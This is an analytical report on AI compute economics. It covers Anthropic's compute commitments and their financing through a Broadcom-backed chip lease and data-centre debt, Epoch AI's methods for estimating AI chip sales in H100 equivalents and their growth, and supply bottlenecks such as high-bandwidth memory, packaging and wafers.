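Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on September 30, including whatever remained of the $65 billion it raised in May. Its initial public offering (IPO) in November, the largest on record, raised $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. Existing shareholders sold some of those shares, so about $79.4 billion went to the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Six chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The September balance, the company's IPO proceeds and the private sale total about $237 billion, before fees and fourth-quarter spending.

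### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $518 billion to $895.4 billion. Reuters reported the lower figure in September from a confidential draft, and MarketWatch calculated a total of up to $807 billion in October, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. MarketWatch's total mixes firm commitments with possible spending. The highest figure is Anthropic's own, from November, and includes contracts it signed after September. Anthropic's figure is the best one to use. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of it is not firm, because it depends on termination rights or on conditions such as permits and financing.

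| Supplier | Commitment | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (chip leases) | About $161.2 billion | Five years per lease | Only on default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| SpaceX's AI unit | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
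| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only on breach or non-delivery |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | In limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Partly |

These seven add up to about $644 billion, so roughly $250 billion is in other agreements. The total also leaves out $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips that Anthropic expects between 2028 and 2031, and more than $20 billion of AMD hardware, because those deals have no fixed amounts.

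About $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. If the larger figure includes the smaller, as it appears to, the payments from October 2027 to December 2030 average

(447.5 − 69.8) / 3.25 = $116 billion a year

That is 1.7 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, not counting staff pay. The company can cover the first year from cash, but the later payments require much more revenue or outside funding.

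### The chip lease

Anthropic has financed one large group of chips without paying for them up front. The chips are Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which Broadcom produces. Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI traced the deal, which works as follows:

1. Anthropic commits to lease more than 1 gigawatt of TPU systems for five years.
2. A company created for this one transaction, called a special purpose vehicle, borrows up to $34.5 billion. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo lead the lenders, who also include Blackstone and several banks.
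3. The vehicle buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, with around $24 billion expected by summer 2027.
4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and gradually repay the loans.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go to the lenders, and Broadcom makes up any remaining shortfall on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

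The vehicle holds only the lease, the racks and the debt, so lenders can judge the deal without valuing the rest of Anthropic. The lenders fall into three groups, or tranches, with different terms.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | US Treasury yield + 1 point | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
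| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

Suppose Anthropic defaults when all $34.5 billion is outstanding, and the racks sell for $15 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders, who are owed $30 billion, receive the $15 billion from the sale and another $15 billion from Broadcom, and the B lenders lose everything. If the racks sell for $32 billion instead, the A1 and A2 lenders get their $30 billion back from the sale, the B lenders get $2 billion, and Broadcom pays nothing.

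The A2 lenders accept 2.75 percentage points less interest than the B lenders. On $24 billion, this saves

0.0275 × $24 billion = $0.66 billion a year

Hutcheson treats the 2.75 points as an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's backstop to the lenders. The A2 lenders are also repaid before the B lenders, so they would accept less than 8.5% even without the backstop. If earlier repayment were worth 1 point, for example, the backstop would account for 1.75 points, or $0.42 billion a year. The saving also applies to the full $24 billion only while all of it is outstanding.

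The bound assumes that investors, who bought $4.5 billion of unprotected debt at 8.5%, would have bought $34.5 billion at the same rate. They might instead have demanded a higher rate or refused to lend that much, in which case the backstop was worth more to Anthropic than $0.66 billion a year.

### The data centers

Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of data center capacity for Anthropic's chips. They will lease it to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which in turn leases it to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

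| Project | Capacity | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |
| Total | 1,428 MW | $15.18 billion | $10.6 million |

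Debt may understate cost, because the developers may also put in their own money. Per gigawatt, $10.6 billion for the buildings and roughly $34.5 billion for the chips add up to about $45 billion, which is between Epoch's figure of $38 billion for a complete data center and Nvidia's $50 billion.

At Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf has promised to complete the buildings, and Fluidstack starts paying rent under a ten-year lease as each one opens. Google's backstop for each building begins only when its lease does, so until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf. They charge 7.75%, more than the A2 lenders charge for the chips. Hutcheson thinks the rate reflects possible construction delays and the limits on Google's support. There is no comparable debt without Google's backstop, so the backstop's value can't be estimated in the same way.

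### Suppliers as investors and guarantors

In return for backing Lake Mariner, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares. Google also owns part of Anthropic, sells it computing capacity and competes with it. Analysts call it circular financing when a supplier funds a customer that then buys the supplier's products. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Google has committed up to $40 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. These sums are about 30% of Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon and 33% of its commitment to Google, so most of the money for those contracts has to come from customers or other investors.

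The private sale of shares in November was also circular, because AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC supply Anthropic or make chips for its suppliers. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives a total of $107.3 billion for the IPO and the private sale. Subtracting the suppliers' $26 billion leaves the $81.3 billion from the IPO, which is the amount outside investors will provide.

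Broadcom is the most exposed. Under a March 2026 deal, Anthropic can pay some of its lease bills by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes instead of cash, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. The notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, and the notes can convert into shares at 85% of the market price. Broadcom could therefore be holding Anthropic's debt just when lenders call on Broadcom's backstop.

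No single company's accounts contain the whole arrangement. Broadcom reports the guarantee, Google its stake, Apollo its loans and Anthropic its lease. *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* (capefearadvisors) therefore recommends reading these filings together.

### Is financing the limit?

Writing for Epoch AI, Hutcheson argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Anthropic announced the $50 billion buildout in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, and lenders arranged much of the debt before its revenue surged. Some lenders accepted B notes with no protection from Broadcom. The companies behind the chip lease intend to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028.

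Events since his August article mostly support him. On October 26, four financial firms agreed to finance another $63 billion of Broadcom equipment for Anthropic. Broadcom's maximum liability is about $43 billion, or 68% of the deal, compared with 84% in the earlier one. Lenders are therefore taking more of the risk, although the two guarantees work differently. Anthropic's expensive purchases of short-term compute also suggest that it had money but lacked capacity.

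The main objection is that suppliers cannot keep guaranteeing larger and larger deals. If 20 gigawatts cost as much per gigawatt as the first chip lease, they would require up to $690 billion of debt. Broadcom's liability would approach $580 billion if it guaranteed the same share as before. Google and Amazon, the other large suppliers, already have negative free cash flow. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, warns that these guarantees protect individual lenders but concentrate risk in the wider financial system. The collateral's value is also uncertain. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA points out that TPUs are harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's chips, because fewer customers can use them.

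Future revenue is also unproven. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expects one or two profitable quarters followed by renewed losses, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Tully worries that Anthropic has fixed its costs for years ahead while its sales remain uncertain.

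Rising interest rates have had little effect so far. Two extra percentage points of interest on $34.5 billion would cost $0.69 billion a year, less than 2% of Anthropic's annualized compute spending. The same increase on $690 billion would cost $13.8 billion a year.

Anthropic is also a favorable test case because its revenue has grown exceptionally fast. Investors were less eager to buy OpenAI's shares in the spring after the company spent heavily on compute, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

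*Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, a sponsored article published by The Information, seems to contradict Hutcheson directly. It quotes executives of Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which all need to raise money. Even so, Lambda's finance chief calls the difficulty "less of a capital problem and more of a choreography problem", meaning that demand appears faster than companies can build.

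Hutcheson's case is stronger for the next year, since Anthropic has more than three times the cash it needs for commitments due by September 2027. His evidence bears much less on 2028 and later. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that AI capex is already close to $1 trillion a year, so a further acceleration in chip production would require dramatic economic changes.

### Signs that financing has begun to bind

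Financing is the limit if a developer wants more capacity at current prices and suppliers can deliver it, but nobody will fund the purchase on terms the developer can accept. A fall in compute spending alone would not prove that financing is the limit, since weak demand or late chips could also cause it.

Interest rates on new deals are probably the earliest sign that lenders are becoming less willing to rely on developers' revenue. An analyst can compare the rate on unprotected debt in the next chip lease with the Treasury yield, and check how much of the debt a supplier guarantees. If the gap widens and the guaranteed share rises back above 84%, lenders have become more cautious. A deal that shrinks or fails after its announcement would be stronger evidence.

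Anthropic's own choices will also provide evidence about whether financing limits its compute. If it pays Broadcom in convertible notes at 9% or more because it can't borrow for less elsewhere, it is short of credit. If it can borrow for less, it has some other reason for using the notes. From early 2027 it can leave the SpaceX contract, which costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Leaving while customers still want more compute than Anthropic can supply would suggest that money had become the constraint, unless it had found cheaper capacity elsewhere. If lenders have released much less than about $24 billion for the chip lease by summer 2027, even though the racks arrived on time, the problem is financing rather than supply.

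## Counting AI chips and their computing power

Chipmakers seldom disclose how many AI chips they sell, so analysts estimate sales from revenue and prices. The most complete public estimates are in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which covers Nvidia from 2022, Google from 2023, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei from 2024. The database counts a chip once it is ready to install, which can be some time before a data center switches it on.

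### Nvidia's fiscal 2025, step by step

In fiscal 2025, which ran from February 2024 to January 2025, Nvidia's data center revenue excluding networking equipment was $102.3 billion. This "compute" revenue includes a little software and cloud service, so Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of it comes from hardware. At 97%, hardware revenue would be $99.2 billion.

Epoch then divides this money among chip models, using what Nvidia tells investors. Nvidia sold $11 billion of Blackwell chips, then its newest generation, in the quarter that ended in January 2025. Epoch attributes about 13% of compute revenue to the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with export rules. Nearly all the rest came from the H100 and H200, two chips from the older Hopper generation that Epoch counts together.

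Epoch then collects prices from press reports and analysts. For 2024 it uses $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200 and $10,000 to $15,000 for an H20. For the B200, the main Blackwell chip at the time, it uses $33,000 to $42,000. The table uses the geometric mean of each range (the square root of the low price times the high price).

| Chip | Revenue | Price | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
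|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.3 billion | $28,200 | 2.67 million | 1 | 2.67 million |
| B200 | $11.0 billion | $37,200 | 0.30 million | 2.53 | 0.75 million |
| H20 | $12.9 billion | $12,200 | 1.06 million | 0.15 | 0.16 million |
| Total | $99.2 billion | | 4.02 million | | 3.58 million |

Epoch's January 2026 table of quarterly sales gives 3.32 million H100 equivalents (H100e) for calendar 2024. That period includes January 2024 instead of January 2025, when Blackwell sales were much higher.

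The mix of chip models matters because a dollar bought very different amounts of computing power depending on the model. A billion dollars bought 68,000 H100e as B200s, 35,500 as H100s and 12,300 as H20s. Dividing all the hardware revenue by the price of an H100 gives 3.52 million H100e, which happens to be nearly right because this method overcounts the H20s and undercounts the B200s by similar amounts. For February to October 2025, when Blackwell chips such as the B200 became dominant, the same method gives 4.2 million H100e, while Epoch's table gives about 6.1 million.

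The total for fiscal 2025 would be 4.05 million H100e if every price were at the bottom of its range, and 3.15 million if every price were at the top. All three prices are unlikely to be that wrong in the same direction, so Epoch's models use Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The middle 90% of the results form a 90% interval. If each price range is itself a 90% interval and the errors are independent, the interval for the total is about 3.25 million to 3.94 million. It should be wider, because the split between models is also uncertain and some errors affect every price. For example, Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, which raises its revenue per chip.

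Epoch's method can be checked against one disclosure from Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwell chips outside China. The Blackwell figure counts dies, the pieces of silicon inside the package, and each Blackwell chip has two, so it equals 3 million chips. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Converted to H100e, its total is 7% below Huang's.

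Epoch AI later found a coding error in its Nvidia model. The model had used higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, which made its chip counts too low.

### Chips without a market price

Google designs its TPUs and buys them from Broadcom, and neither company says how many are made. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates the number from Broadcom's revenue from AI chips. Broadcom's executives have said that 65% to 70% of this revenue comes from custom processors and the rest from networking. The paper divides Google's estimated share of the custom-processor revenue by an estimated price per TPU, which is the production cost plus Broadcom's profit margin.

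For the third quarter of 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs with a combined capacity of 2 million H100e:

2,000,000 / 800,000 = 2.5 H100e per chip

The number of chips rose by about 65% from the second quarter, while their total computing power doubled, so the second-quarter figures were about 485,000 chips and 1 million H100e, or 2.1 H100e per chip. In Epoch's January table, Google's Ironwood chip (TPU v7) counts as 2.33 H100e and the older v6e as 0.93. An average of 2.5 is possible only if some of the chips were more powerful than Ironwood. Broadcom began shipping a next-generation TPU in its fiscal third quarter, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

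Broadcom's revenue is large enough for this many chips. It sold $16.7 billion of AI semiconductors in that fiscal quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. If custom processors still made up 65% to 70% of those sales, they brought in $10.9 billion to $11.7 billion. At Epoch's earlier estimate of $11,700 per Ironwood chip, 800,000 TPUs would cost $9.4 billion. That leaves $1.5 billion to $2.3 billion for other customers' processors, and Broadcom is increasing production of chips for OpenAI and Meta, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. This is a weak check because Epoch's method also starts from Broadcom's revenue.

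The other companies require different evidence:

- Amazon had about 1.3 million of its Trainium2 chips in two large data center campuses around the end of 2025. You and colleagues judged that this was about half of all Trainium2 chips, so they estimated 2.5 million in total, with a range of 2 million to 3 million. Epoch now relies mainly on a figure that Amazon disclosed.
- AMD reports AI chips and ordinary server processors together. The main anchor is its statement that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024.
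- For Huawei, Epoch combines other analysts' estimates. Most put 2024 shipments of the Ascend 910B at 400,000 to 450,000, but the Financial Times reported 200,000.

Epoch is most confident in its Nvidia estimates and least confident in its Amazon estimates. Its intervals are also wider, relative to the estimates, when a chip is new. For example, the interval for the H100 and H200 in the first quarter of 2024 is 467,000 to 647,000 chips, while the interval for Ironwood in the third quarter of 2025 is 24,000 to 78,000.

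### Why the growth estimate fell from 3.3 to 2.5

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that global computing capacity was growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, and in October that the factor was 2.5. Epoch described the January figure as growth in "total available computing capacity", but both estimates are of growth in the H100e sold each quarter. Epoch got the January figure by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales. A slope of b per year means that sales multiply by e^b each year, so a growth factor of 3.3 corresponds to a slope of 1.19.

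The main difference is the period. The January trend starts in 2022 and includes the surge of 2023, when Nvidia was rapidly increasing production of the H100. The October trend starts in 2024. Adding up the chips in the January table shows how much this matters:

| Period | H100e sold in first quarter of period | H100e sold in last quarter of period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 to Q3 2025 | 71,000 | 3.89 million | 3.4× |
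| Q4 2022 to Q4 2023 | 91,000 | 534,000 | 5.9× |
| Q1 2024 to Q3 2025 | 925,000 | 3.89 million | 2.6× |

The data behind the 3.3 figure therefore already showed growth of about 2.6 times a year since early 2024. Most of the drop from 3.3 to 2.5 comes from leaving out 2022 and 2023, and a slowdown in 2026 can explain only a little of it.

The growth estimate also depends on whether incomplete quarters are included. Fitting a line to only the complete quarters in the January table gives growth of 3.9 times a year, because the surge in the middle makes the line steeper. Including the incomplete quarters at each end lowers this to 3.4 times, close to Epoch's figure. For example, the last quarter covers only October for Nvidia, so sales appear to fall sharply.

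Changes in coverage have the opposite effect, because sales appear to jump when Amazon, AMD and Huawei enter the data in the first quarter of 2024. The three companies accounted for 25% of sales in that quarter. Epoch expects their entry to have little effect on the growth rate because they made up less than 10% of total production by then, but that share is cumulative, and the trend is fitted to quarterly sales. From the fourth quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, sales grew by a factor of 3.9 a year for all companies and 3.6 for Nvidia and Google alone.

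Over three years, quarterly sales would grow 36-fold at the January rate and 16-fold at the October rate. The newer rate is the better starting point because 2023 was exceptional. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, according to Epoch AI. The apparent slowdown may also be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had booked no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

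In an older Epoch AI series, the total installed computing power of Nvidia chips has grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since 2019. This growth rate differs from the other two in the quantity measured, coverage and period.

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates Epoch's figure of more than 15 million H100e for the world's stock of AI chips to January 8, 2026. Later that month, the table of quarterly sales added up to 16.5 million H100e by the end of September 2025. If quarterly sales then grew 2.5 times a year, the stock reached about 45 million H100e by the end of September 2026. Like Epoch's count, this projection does not subtract retired chips, since recent sales are so large that older chips make little difference.

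### Computing power per dollar

An older Epoch series showed chip performance per dollar growing 37% a year, while the current one shows 49% a year since 2023. Over five years, performance per dollar would grow to 4.8 times its starting level at the lower rate and 7.3 times at the higher rate.

Epoch AI's current series measures how much computing power each inflation-adjusted dollar of AI chip spending bought on average in each quarter, so it depends on which chips customers buy as well as the prices of individual models. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips grew to a majority of new spending.

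The January sales table shows the same pattern, although it does not adjust for inflation and uses one fixed price per chip model:

| Quarter | Spending on chips | H100e sold | Cost per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2023 | $6.4 billion | 0.24 million | $26,100 |
| Q2 2024 | $24.2 billion | 1.07 million | $22,600 |
| Q3 2025 | $51.2 billion | 3.89 million | $13,100 |

The 2024 row leaves out Amazon's older chips, which have no price in the table. Performance per dollar grew 36% a year over the whole period, but 54% a year from the second quarter of 2024. Changing only the starting date can therefore change the growth rate by more than the difference between Epoch's two series.

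Comparing individual chips by release date gives lower growth rates. At the table's prices, an H100 offers 1.5 times the performance per dollar of an A100, which came out about two years and four months earlier, a gain of about 20% a year. The gain from the H100 to the B200, which came out roughly two years later, is about 31% a year. A series based on spending can rise faster because customers also switch from expensive suppliers to cheaper ones.

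At Epoch's estimated prices, computing power equivalent to one H100 (1 H100e) costs about $14,600 on Nvidia's B200 and $5,000 on Google's Ironwood TPU. Part of the difference is Nvidia's profit, which the B200 price includes. The Ironwood price is what Google pays Broadcom, not what an outside customer would pay. If Google's share of chip production rises, average performance per dollar improves even if no chip gets better or cheaper. Epoch plans to change its TPU prices to include what outside customers such as Anthropic pay, which would make the improvement look smaller.

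### What the 8-bit rating leaves out

A chip's rated 8-bit performance is the most arithmetic it could do in a second if it never had to wait for data. The rating doesn't account for memory, the links between chips or how reliable the software is. Epoch AI considers H100e most accurate for training, which usually depends more on arithmetic than on memory speed.

When chips run a finished model, they have to read its weights from memory to produce each new word or part of a word. A weight stored in 8 bits takes up one byte and needs two operations, a multiplication and an addition. A chip that reads 3 trillion bytes a second can therefore supply data for only 6 trillion operations a second when it serves one user, or 0.3% of the H100's rating of 1,979 trillion. Serving many users at once helps because the chip can use each weight for all of them, but it also has to store and read the text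 of every user's session. Reasoning models add to the problem because they write long outputs, and users still expect quick answers. *RPU* (2026), which proposes a chip designed around memory speed, describes inference as increasingly limited by memory for these reasons.

H100e doesn't reflect differences in memory, as Nvidia's mid-generation upgrades show. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, but each counts as 1 H100e. Epoch's table lists both the B200 and the B300 at 2.53 H100e, although the B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory. The table prices the B200 at $37,000 and the B300 at $43,000, so the B300 looks 14% worse in H100e per dollar, even though customers were paying for memory that makes it more useful.

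Tests on real models can also change the ranking or narrow the gap between chips. In SemiAnalysis's inference tests, Ironwood delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than the B200 and B300. Based on the chips' ratings and Epoch's prices, its advantage over the B200 would be nearly 200%. The two comparisons use different costs, since SemiAnalysis counts the full cost of owning and running the system, but the ratings alone still aren't enough to determine which chip is the better buy.

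Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which takes memory and chip links into account, addresses part of this problem. Dividing the index's 4.6-fold yearly growth in agentic inference capacity by the 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit capacity gives the improvement per unit of rated performance:

4.6 / 2.6 = 1.77

Each H100e therefore supported about 77% more agentic inference than a year earlier. The doubling time was 5.5 months by the new index and 8.7 months by the old measure.

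The 2.6 figure is better suited to forecasting training runs, and the 4.6 figure to estimating how much work AI agents could do. The new index's accuracy depends on its assumptions about a typical agentic task, and a chip's advantage may be smaller on short questions that need less memory.

### Checks against power, revenue and trade

Epoch AI calculates that the chips in its January estimate would draw more than 10 gigawatts at full power. That is about 670 watts per H100e, which is plausible because an H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B300 at about 550 watts per H100e. However, Epoch AI calculates power by multiplying the number of chips by their rated wattage, so the total isn't independent evidence of the chip count.

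A company's own statement of its power capacity is better evidence, if the analyst allows for the power used by equipment other than the chips. In an illustrative calculation, Epoch AI assigns 1,500 watts to each H100, including its share of the servers and other computing equipment. A site with 100 megawatts for computing would then hold about 67,000 H100s. Dividing by the chip's own 700 watts would give 143,000. If the 100 megawatts covers the whole site, the analyst also has to allow for cooling and other facility overheads.

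Nvidia's results provide another test every quarter. Growth in computing power should equal growth in spending multiplied by growth in performance per dollar. If computing power grows 2.5 times a year and performance per dollar 1.49 times, spending on chips should grow

2.5 / 1.49 = 1.68 times a year

Nvidia's compute revenue averaged $8.5 billion a month in fiscal 2025 and $12.3 billion from February to October 2025. That is an increase of 45% between the midpoints of the two periods, or about 53% a year, compared with the predicted 68%. Nvidia's revenue can grow more slowly than total spending if Google and Amazon gain share. In later quarters, revenue growth far above 68% would suggest that the 2.5 estimate is too low or that chip prices are rising. The July 2026 quarter contained no Rubin revenue, so any estimate that counts Rubin sales up to that point is wrong.

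Epoch combines customs records with estimates of domestic production, and finds that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. China's share is lower in the sales data. Huawei's chips and the models that Nvidia made for China total 1.09 million H100e in the January table, or 6% of all computing power listed. The table leaves out smaller Chinese chipmakers, smuggled chips and everything sold in 2026, any of which could account for some of the difference.

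Customs data count chips by location, not by owner, so chips that a Chinese company owns or rents in another country count toward that country's share. Epoch AI's separate estimates by owner include chips that mainland Chinese customers bought legally but leave out smuggled ones.

Trade records provide some evidence of how large the smuggling is. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $35,000 per H100, including the server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 90,000 H100s. Grunewald and Fist estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips reached China illegally in 2024 alone. Even several times that number would add only a few percentage points to China's share of the world's computing power.

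## Finding what limits the supply of chips and data centers

An AI chip passes through several companies' factories before it reaches a data center, and the slowest stage determines how much computing power the industry can add. That stage changes over time. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging limited chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory became the limit during 2025.

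### The production chain

Production starts with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon discs called wafers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines used to make the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make processor wafers. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. TSMC then mounts the processor and the HBM side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, in a packaging process called CoWoS. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn assemble the finished chips into servers, which go into a data center with cooling and a power supply.

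| Stage | Main suppliers | Time to expand | Public figure to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | Demand exceeds capacity in 2027 and 2028 | EUV machines sold each quarter |
| Processor wafers | TSMC | 15 to 20 months for a factory announced in October 2026 | Capex and factory opening dates |
| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Years for a new factory | Profit margins and share of future output under contract |
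| Packaging | TSMC | About a year in 2025 | AI chips' share of CoWoS output |
| Server assembly | Foxconn and other contract manufacturers | Probably less than for a chip factory | Manufacturers' monthly sales |
| Building | Cloud companies and developers such as Crusoe | Just over 1 year to 3.6 years | Satellite images and permits |
| Power | Utilities, grid operators, turbine makers | Varies by region | Grid operators' reports of large new customers |

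Server assembly is the hardest stage to track because Epoch AI's component data cover only the chip itself. The delay between a chip's sale and its use, which Epoch normally assumes to be one quarter, provides indirect evidence. If the delay grows, the limit is probably in assembly, buildings or power rather than chip production.

### A test for the binding constraint

To compare the stages, an analyst has to express them all in the same unit, such as H100e a year or gigawatts a year. The stage with the smallest capacity is the binding constraint. For memory, the conversion is

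H100e a year = gigabytes of HBM a year / gigabytes per H100e

Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM and counts as 2.53 H100e, so it needs 114 gigabytes per H100e.

Total HBM output is hard to find, but there is a shortcut. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates how many chips Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon made, works out the components they needed, and compares this with the total supply of each component. Dividing chip output by the share of a component's supply that it used gives the most chips that component could have supported. The industry sold about 3.9 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025, including Huawei's small output. Using the four designers' shares from around that time:

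| Component | Share of supply used | Ceiling, H100e a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | Nearly all (97% assumed) | 4.0 million |
| CoWoS packaging | 80–85% | 4.6–4.9 million |
| Processor wafers | About 11% | 35 million |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) had the lowest ceiling. The ceiling for wafers was unrealistically high, since reaching it would leave none for phones, PCs or networking chips, but AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding the companies that make those products. They could not get more HBM this way because they were already buying nearly all of it.

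These ceilings depend on estimates of production and supply, so they need a check against market evidence. When a component is scarce, its price and its suppliers' margins should rise, deliveries should take longer, and customers should redesign their products to use less of it.

### Memory in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates that HBM accounted for 63% of the component costs of AI chips in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 52% in the first quarter of 2024. Considering only the uncertainty in HBM costs, the range is 60% to 67% for the later quarter and 48% to 56% for the earlier one. The ranges overlap only if the cost estimates for all the other components are also wrong in the opposite direction. The increase doesn't prove a shortage, because newer chips carry more memory. The B300, for example, has twice as much as the H200.

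Suppliers' margins are better evidence. SK hynix (2026) reported an operating margin of 80% for the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue had risen 328% in a year and its operating profit 632%, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). The margin a year earlier was therefore

0.80 × 4.28 / 7.32 = 47%

By contrast, TSMC's gross margin fell from 67.7% in the second quarter to 66.4% in the third, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. TSMC attributed the fall mainly to starting up its newest production process. Margins reflect scarcity only if a supplier charges as much as customers will pay, and TSMC may choose not to. SK hynix's margin also covers ordinary server memory and flash storage, so it indicates a shortage of memory in general, not just HBM.

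Some customers also plan to use HBM stacks with eight layers instead of twelve, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), and media reports name Nvidia as one of them. The same number of memory chips then makes 50% more stacks, so customers can build more AI chips with less memory in each. This uses more packaging per gigabyte of memory, which suggests that memory is scarcer than packaging.

SK hynix says customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can supply. Some may be asking for more than they need, as buyers often do in a shortage, although the company's long-term contracts use deposits to discourage this.

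Forecasts of when the shortage will end have moved later. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the shortage would probably last through 2027. In October, SK hynix said its HBM and ordinary memory were "effectively sold out" through 2029 and that demand would exceed supply through 2030. Signed contracts cover only a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, so the claim about 2029 also relies on deals still under negotiation.

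SK hynix benefits when customers expect a long shortage, and its own investment will help determine how long the shortage lasts. Its M15X factory in South Korea should reach full capacity by the end of 2026. The company is speeding up construction of other factory buildings, but it will open their clean rooms in phases and install equipment in line with demand, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*.

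The company expects demand for memory chips of the type used in HBM to grow by about 25% in 2027, but the computing power of AI chips sold has been growing by 150% a year. For that growth to continue, HBM will have to take a larger share of memory production, or AI chips will have to use less memory per H100-equivalent of computing power.

### Wafers, packaging and lithography

Packaging looks less scarce than it did in 2024. TSMC has promised enough CoWoS capacity to meet demand, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Customers also have some alternatives, such as Intel's EMIB packaging.

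Processor wafers are more likely to become the next bottleneck. Nvidia's new Rubin chips use TSMC's 3-nanometer process, so AI companies will need a larger share of TSMC's most advanced capacity. udn reports that TSMC expects its 2-nanometer capacity to more than double in 2027. But an additional 3-nanometer factory in Tainan won't start production until the first half of 2028. By the end of September, TSMC had spent $40.6 billion of the $60 billion to $64 billion it planned to invest in 2026. To reach even the lower figure, it would have to spend $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, 40% more than in the third.

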